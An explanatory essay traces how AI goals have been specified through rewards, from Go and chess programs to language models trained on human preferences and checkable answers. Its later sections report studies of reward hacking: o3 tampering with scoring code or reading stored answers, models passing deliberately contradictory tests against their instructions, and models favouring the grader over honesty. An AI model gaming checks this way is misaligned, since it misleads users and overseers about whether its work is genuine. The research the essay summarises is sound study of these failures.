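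Researchers trained agents on proxy rewards and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often got more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Small networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because joining would have slowed everyone else.

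Suppose, for example, that nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30, and the average over all ten is 9 × 30 / 10 = 27. Stopping raises the average speed, but the driver of the stopped car never reaches their destination.

The change from joining to stopping was abrupt. Pan and his colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, after sudden physical changes such as freezing. A designer who tested the proxy on small networks would see sensible driving and might have no warning that a larger network would behave differently.

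The experiments are stronger evidence than a collection of anecdotes because the researchers chose the tasks and rewards first, then systematically varied the agents' abilities. But they chose proxies they knew to be wrong, so the results cannot show how often designers make such errors. They could measure the harm only because each simulation had a formula for the true reward, which designers outside a simulation do not have.

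### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could ever maximize a proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three routines, and a camera that mostly sees the hall provides the proxy score:

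| Routine | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the hall | 1 | 9 |
| Clean the whole house | 10 | 10 |

The three routines rank in the same order under both rewards. If the robot has to choose one routine and stick to it, the proxy is unhackable, even though it gives far too much reward for cleaning the hall.

Now suppose the robot can also choose at random. If it tosses a coin each day between cleaning the whole house and doing nothing, it earns an average of 5 on both measures. Switching from the coin toss to cleaning only the hall raises the proxy from 5 to 9 but lowers the true reward from 5 to 1, so the proxy is now hackable.

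Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies or cannot act at random.

Their definition is very strict. In the example, cleaning the whole house is best on both measures, so a robot that maximized the proxy perfectly would do what its owner wants. The theorem guarantees that some change of policy will raise the proxy and do harm, but not that training will lead the agent to make that change. A chess program whose reward is the result of the game avoids the problem if its designer wants only good results, because the reward and the goal then rank every policy in the same order.

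## 2016 to 2023: Go, and the claim that reward is enough

In 2017 DeepMind described programs that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against themselves, with the result of the game as their only reward. They beat champion programs at all three games. Some leading researchers drew on this success to argue that every kind of intelligence could come from maximizing a single reward.

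### Learning from the result alone

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and wins by controlling more of the board. For years the best programs were only as good as strong amateurs. According to Plaat, experts thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly from human games. One neural network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself, while another learned to estimate who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

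Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program received the positions of the stones, the legal moves, and a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From each position, its network produced a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result. A search then tried out 1,600 continuations and produced a better set of move probabilities, π. Once the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce:

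(z − v)² − π · log p

The published formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small. If the network estimates 0.4 and the player wins, the first part is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and it shrinks as the estimate moves towards 1. The second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. A better network then improves the next search.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. In Go, learning from the results of games had produced a stronger player than learning to agree with experts, which was how Samuel's checkers program had improved.

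AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games, with a reward of 0 for a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-designed evaluation function. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its search was much more selective, as Shannon had hoped chess programs would be.

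Unlike Deep Blue and Samuel's checkers program, AlphaZero needed no hand-written rules about what makes a position good. Its success was strong evidence that a designer can state only the final goal and let the program learn how to reach it. But AlphaZero also relied on the rules of the game, which let a computer simulate millions of games and judge every result correctly with no extra work. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized processors to generate AlphaZero's practice games. An architect cannot similarly try out millions of houses to learn which ones suit a family.

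### Who has won at Go?

Even in Go, programmers had to define the goal more exactly than people do. A game ends when both players pass in a row, usually with some "dead" stones still on the board, meaning stones their owner could not save if play continued. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

Computer Go needs a way to score finished games without discussion between the players. Under the widely used Tromp–Taylor rules, every stone on the board counts as alive. Players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their own colour. Suppose White surrounds an area of 30 points that contains one dead black stone. Human players would remove the stone and give White 30 points. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, Black gets a point for the stone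 and the 29 empty points count for nobody because they touch both colours, so White has to capture the stone before passing.

AlphaGo Zero trained with this scoring, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. The difference rarely matters between good players who know the rules, because White has time to capture the stone. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exploited it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which describes two attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

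Researchers trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. In the first experiment, KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, which made it about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the computer's count gave the adversary the win. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, although human amateurs could beat it. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

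Some Go players objected that this was a technicality, since KataGo had already won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on several sets of rules, most often a slightly modified version of the Tromp–Taylor rules. They had set it to use those rules and switched off its options for playing in a more human way, so KataGo lost at the task it had trained for.

That answers the charge of unfairness well, but the objection still shows a difference between the two goals. Someone who wanted a program that was good at Go as people play it would not count these games as losses. The adversary met the win condition without playing well, by exploiting the difference between the players' agreement and the mechanical test that programmers had replaced it with.

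The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the repair created a new weakness in standoffs called *seki*, where whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the repaired version had to move and lost by 25.5.

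A new adversary, trained against the repaired version, found an attack that doesn't depend on scoring. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with a search of 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million steps. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

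Losing a huge group loses the game under any rules of Go, so KataGo's reward was not at fault. KataGo probably made this mistake because such rings rarely came up in self-play, and even a correct reward can fix only the mistakes that lose games during training. When KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the adversary's win rate fell almost to zero. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program when that program used 4,096 search steps per move.

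### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Researchers usually study perception, language and social intelligence separately and give each its own objective, such as labelling photographs correctly. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a single objective, maximizing reward, could produce all of them. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and mislead other squirrels about them. On this view, each of these abilities exists because it helps earn the reward.

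"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its leading example. Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these as parts of a single skill, using one reward. The paper argues that if maximizing wins produced these abilities in an environment as simple as Go, maximizing reward in one as rich as the natural world might produce every ability associated with intelligence. It also conjectures that agents could learn these abilities by trial and error, but offers no guarantee about how much experience they would need.

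"Reward is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward may matter little. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and set up a pebble-collecting company.

In "Reward Is Enough", Silver and colleagues clearly generalize from a board game, but they do not conclude that goals are easy to state. They explicitly separate their proposal from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. They claim that pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world would require intelligence. A badly chosen reward would serve that purpose as well as a good one, but it would not work as well for someone who wanted a particular result, such as a clean kitchen. The evidence is thin for such a broad claim. The paper's other practical examples are Atari games and a robot that grasps objects, and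 the paper acknowledges that all its examples are far narrower than the natural world.

In a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They add that *Reward is enough* does not suggest what reward would suit an AI meant to serve people.

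### Several goals in one number

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have a single clear objective, but they mainly object that most other tasks have several. A self-driving car should be quick, save energy and avoid harming anyone. "Reward is enough" proposes weighting such objectives and adding them up, but some reasonable choices never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

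Suppose a car can drive in three styles. The fast style scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the cautious style scores 0 and 10, and the balanced style scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the balanced style never has the highest total, whatever the weights, even though many passengers would prefer it.

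This is a limitation of weighted sums that a different formula can avoid. Scoring each style by the lower of its two marks would give the balanced style 4 and the others 0.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. An owner might always want the safer trip, however small the difference, and consider speed only to break ties. If safety and speed are both scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying safety by 11 and adding speed gives the right order, much as Shannon's 200 points for the king put checkmate ahead of everything else. But if both scores vary continuously, no single number can reproduce the owner's ordering.

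Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping a separate number for each objective, so that people can see the trade-offs and change them later. This would not help with an objective that the designer never thought to include.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. They prove that she cannot always do so with a *Markov reward*, the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation and action.

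For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms forever. In each room, it either always plays music or always stays silent. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Let M₁ and S₁ be the total discounted rewards from always choosing music or silence in room 1, and M₂ and S₂ the same for room 2.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
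| Music | Silence | M₁ + S₂ | Yes |
| Silence | Music | S₁ + M₂ | Yes |
| Music | Music | M₁ + M₂ | No |
| Silence | Silence | S₁ + S₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to M₁ + S₁ + M₂ + S₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The owner therefore cannot choose rewards that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a list of acceptable policies, in small environments with a few situations and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward.

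This limitation matters less in practice than it may seem. The owner could reward music in room 1 and silence in room 2, and the robot would learn an acceptable policy, though the reward wouldn't express that the opposite arrangement is just as good. The owner could express the whole task by letting the robot remember what it did in the last room and rewarding it for doing the opposite.

A designer who already knows the right action in every situation can always construct a suitable reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes one that gives +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. In chess, this would require knowing the best move in every position, and a designer who knew that would not need to train a program.

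### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. Given their reading of the reward hypothesis, they prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

1. *Completeness:* for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
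2. *Transitivity:* someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to chocolate.
3. *Independence:* someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. *Continuity:* if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.
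5. *Temporal γ-indifference:* putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a single number u can measure how good each history is, but a reward based on u might depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that dependence. If an experience t comes before a history h, then:

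u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the experience, and γ(t) is the discount applied to what follows. The musical robot's owner violates the fifth condition by preferring silence in room 2 after music in room 1, but music in room 2 after silence in room 1. Discounting can't produce this reversal, because multiplying a preference by a factor from 0 to 1 can weaken it but never reverse it. An owner with strict priorities violates continuity, because no gain in speed, however likely, would make up for even a tiny chance of a less safe trip.

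Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or regards them as equally good. This rules out some goals that people take seriously, since someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not regard them as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that representing a goal as a reward excludes values that cannot be compared.

Groups can violate transitivity even when each member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three designs A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single reward can match all three preferences, because it would have to rate A above itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems that learn a reward from many people's pooled judgements.

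### Whether anyone can write the reward down

These theorems concern whether a suitable reward exists. Even when one does, a person may not be able to write it down. For Go, played under rules a program can apply, a suitable reward exists and a person can write it down. But a taxi passenger may have preferences that satisfy all five conditions and still be unable to say how many minutes of delay would justify a slightly lower risk of injury.

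Both teams of theorists provide efficient procedures for constructing a reward when one exists, but the procedures require information that people find hard to give. Abel and colleagues' method starts from a complete list of acceptable policies and an exact description of the environment. Bowling and colleagues' method starts from preferences that already satisfy their conditions. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose one.

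In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) later compared rewards to a language. They point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences it represents. Rewards can express preferences but don't supply them, so a designer has to know what is preferable before putting it into numbers.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a true reward for the designer's wishes exists but is "too complex to codify exactly", so the agent has to maximize a proxy. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that describing a squirrel as maximizing "survival" does not help anyone build a reward that would produce a squirrel's behaviour.

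"Reward is enough" allows for goals that nobody can write as a formula. In a footnote, it suggests that occasional human inspection could determine how clean a robot has left the kitchen. It also proposes questionnaires and thumbs-up buttons for goals of the kind "I'll know it when I see it". A person can then supply the reward without defining cleanliness, but a robot could fool the inspector, as the simulated hand fooled the people who rated its grasp.

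## 2017 to 2026: language models and the return to checkable goals

A learning program may need thousands of hours of practice, so a person can't judge every attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the human work to between fifteen minutes and five hours per task. They had in mind jobs such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Almost anyone can recognize a scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to define a suitable reward for such jobs using a robot's sensor readings.

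### Learning a reward from comparisons

In this method, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give higher numbers to the clips that people prefer. Meanwhile, the agent keeps training to maximize the predicted reward.

If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predictor's estimate of the chance that a person will prefer the first clip is:

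P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted rewards total R₁ = 3 for the first clip and R₂ = 2 for the second, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person picks the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Christiano and his colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess. A lead of 1.15 in predicted reward corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. They also assume that people choose at random one time in ten, because people sometimes get even easy comparisons wrong.

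The person has the same role as Minsky's comparator, a device that can pick the better of two melodies without a definition of a good one. The predictor turns the person's choices into a number for the agent to maximize.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers needed tasks that already had a reward, so they used simulated robots and Atari games and hid the reward from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human choices beat a standard method trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert, the agents trained on human choices never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are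 confusing.

The researchers then taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

A learned reward is still a proxy for what people want. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor learned just part of what people wanted. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could respond to strange behaviour as it appeared.

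### Chatbots without a win condition

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. That skill alone doesn't make it a useful assistant. No rule can determine whether a model has explained black holes well to a six-year-old, so developers turned to human preferences.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach that became standard, using OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the main example. Developers first train the language model to imitate good example answers. They then train a reward model on people's judgements and use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score highly on it. The second stage is the method Christiano and colleagues had tried on robots, with written answers in place of video clips.

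Reward models can learn preferences that nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers that did not. Models trained on those scores began to mention creatures, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures persistently.

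If a chess program overvalued knights, lost games would expose the error. Conversations have no win or loss to show that a chatbot overvalues goblins, so a person has to notice it.

### Answers a program can check

Researchers could avoid learned rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A reward based on such a check, called a *verifiable reward*, applies only to what McCarthy in 1956 called well-defined problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a detailed account of the method in January 2025.

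The company's researchers started with a language model trained only to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model produced 16 answers to each question. For math questions, it had to put its final answer in a set place, where a program compared it with the correct one. For programming questions, a computer ran the model's code on tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer.

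Training then compared the 16 answers with one another. An answer with reward r received the adjusted score:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, which is Minsky's plateau problem again.

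The researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, although the training did not reward these behaviors directly.

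Guo and colleagues said they didn't use a learned reward model here because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more resources and complicated the process.

But a checker measures only what its designers thought to check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, but this didn't lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but the team kept it because people prefer readable solutions.

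DeepSeek-R1 also had to answer ordinary questions, so its developers returned to learned rewards. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and used another language model instead of people to choose the better answer in each pair. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because they had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. They expected machines to surpass people at any task that a program can check effectively, and named writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to build.

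### Proofs and research papers

Their forecast has held up well in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved by mathematicians or AI systems. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

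djbinder found no sign that AI does best at finding counterexamples, even though a computer can try many candidates and test each one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models in November. He posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten other problems, which had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each, though the company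 did not say how many more it had spent money on without success.

The number of solved problems shows what AI can do when proposed solutions can be checked reliably, but it can't show how much verifiable rewards contributed, since the models also had more computing power and better general training.

Someone still has to state each problem exactly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of which AI systems have since attempted. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A proof checker can confirm that a proof settles the problem as stated, but not that the statement matches what Erdős meant.

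AI research itself allows a closer comparison between checkable and open-ended work. Agents built from language models have beaten human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small model, where a program measures the improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without such a measure. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

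The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to the authors' own, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

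Kirgis and his colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. When a reviewer says that an experiment doesn't answer the question, the researcher has a reason to start again, but no number that rises with each small correction.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, though newer models may well do better.

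The grading also shows that research relies on reviewers' judgment in place of a win condition. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. Elo ratings would be of little use if chess results were this unreliable.

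### Passing the tests

In programming, a verifiable reward usually depends on tests that run the code on examples and check the results. The customer wants a program that works, and passing the tests is only evidence that it does. *Specification gaming* is possible whenever code can pass the tests without doing what the customer wants.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes many cases of reward hacking on software and AI research tasks. Some models interfered with the scoring, and others found the stored answer that the scorer compared theirs against. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection. Overall, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the second collection. METR suggests this may be because the models could read the whole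 scoring program there, although those tasks may also have been harder.

The program steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have recognized that circling a lagoon was wrong. OpenAI's o3, however, could recognize when it had departed from the user's goal. After one such case, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so a clearer statement of the goal would not have given it any new information.

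METR tried giving clearer instructions on a task where o3 planned to game the scoring in 80% of its first responses. When the prompt asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the figure was 95%. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is between 16 runs and 19. That is too small to conclude that the request made things worse, but it clearly didn't help. MIRI reproduces part of the results.

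METR also considers a more innocent explanation, that models might treat the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. When METR added another instruction, presenting the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still gamed the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that the story was contrived and that the model might have recognized it as false. People who did METR's tasks for comparison could earn more money with higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did.

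Finding such cases usually takes careful reading, because a very high score can also come from a clever solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions when the two disagreed, so any model that passed had disobeyed.

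In a version of the benchmark with one altered test per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large, realistic software projects but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. More capable models generally passed more often, but the newer Claude models in the experiment passed less often than an older one.

Unlike METR, Zhong and colleagues found that wording could matter a lot. In another version, which used short problems with directly contradictory tests, changing the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the large projects, strict wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. The rate fell to 9% when the model could also end the task by asking for a person's help.

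METR prompted o3 to avoid improper methods, but the METR results described here don't mention any option to report that the task could not be done. The contrast suggests that giving a model an acceptable way to fail helps. Games rarely offer one, since a player earns no points for reporting a problem with the rules. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiments the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

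Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, where reading the tests is a legitimate way to find out what the code should do.

### Working for the grader

Training on checkable answers could teach a model to solve problems, or to work out what the checking program rewards and produce that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the checker rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

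Researchers took copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another on documents that said the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model whose only goal was to be honest, or to finish the task, would behave the same way whichever documents it had been trained on.

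| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On a set of 14 programming tests, the later copies also tended to follow the grader's preferences more when these differed from those of users or developers. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

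In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find it. The original result may still be correct, since Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, but the failure to reproduce it shows that training on checkable answers doesn't always have this effect.

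Højmark and colleagues call the behaviour *reward-seeking*. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), one of the researchers on that project, distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without seeking it, since it was not aware that a reward existed. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a test but does the work properly because it decides that the grader would probably notice. Better tests would stop the boat, but they would only give the second model more reason to behave when it expects to be checked.

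Training a model on more varied tasks may not work against reward-seeking, though it is a natural remedy when a model learns a narrow trick. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler model, reached a similar conclusion earlier that year.

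Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them has just 100 chances to earn reward, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward is useful in all 10,000 attempts.

The habit of doing what the user meant is also useful in all 10,000, as long as the graders reward it. Variety therefore favors reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but not necessarily over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over good intentions when graders make mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then gets more reward than one that follows the user.

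### Checklists for open-ended work

Developers have also tried to extend this kind of training to open-ended tasks by using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total score. For a report on flood defences, the criteria might include citing recent rainfall figures, comparing costs and recommending a design that would hold back the water.

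An answer can meet every criterion on the list and still fail at something the list leaves out, just as a house can meet all the requirements Simon's architect collects and still fall short in other ways.

The criteria also differ in difficulty. If a rubric has ten equally weighted items and nine are easy, an answer can score 0.9 without doing the one thing that matters most. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents on tasks that involve several online services, reports this problem in agents that had already learned from examples. Their rubric scores were high because they met most of the easy criteria, but they still had trouble completing whole tasks. The researchers changed the reward to emphasize completion more. The new reward rose from about 0.69 early in training to 0.79, and the agents' scores on eight separate benchmarks rose by an average of 1.2 points, though at least one fell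 slightly.

Those separate benchmarks are important because training is meant to raise the reward, so a rising reward is weak evidence on its own. *SciLENS* (2026) describes a system that searches scientific papers and summarises their findings, trained on a mixture of rubric scores. The reward climbed steeply and levelled off near 80, which the researchers took as confirmation that the system had learned to write more thorough and better-checked summaries. The reward would also have risen with a rubric that favoured long sentences, so someone has to judge the summaries by a standard that was not part of the training to find out whether they are good.

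### Games as tests again

Games have returned as benchmarks for language models. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where models play against one another. It began with chess, and o3 won the first tournament. One attraction, as in Shannon's day, is that nobody has to argue about who won. Another is that opponents improve along with the models, so the test doesn't become too easy, as a fixed list of questions does. The organizers later added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk, lie and vote to eliminate one another. Werewolf has a win condition as exact as that of chess, although much of the skill lies in persuasion.

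ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Earlier game-playing programs didn't need to discover the goal, because their programmers had always supplied it as a rule or a reward. But each ARC-AGI-3 game still has a fixed goal that its designer wrote into the code.

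## Did games teach researchers that goals are easy to state?

To show that games taught AI researchers to expect clear goals, a historian would need evidence that they carried this expectation from games into other work and that they probably would not have learned it elsewhere.

### Who has made the claim

Even the writers who come closest do not claim that games taught researchers that goals are easy to state. Ensmenger argues that chess narrowed the field's *methods*, because tournaments rewarded deep search and programmers neglected other approaches. Old programs and tournament records can support a thesis like that, but they are much weaker evidence of what the programmers believed about goals in medicine or housekeeping, and Ensmenger does not discuss those beliefs.

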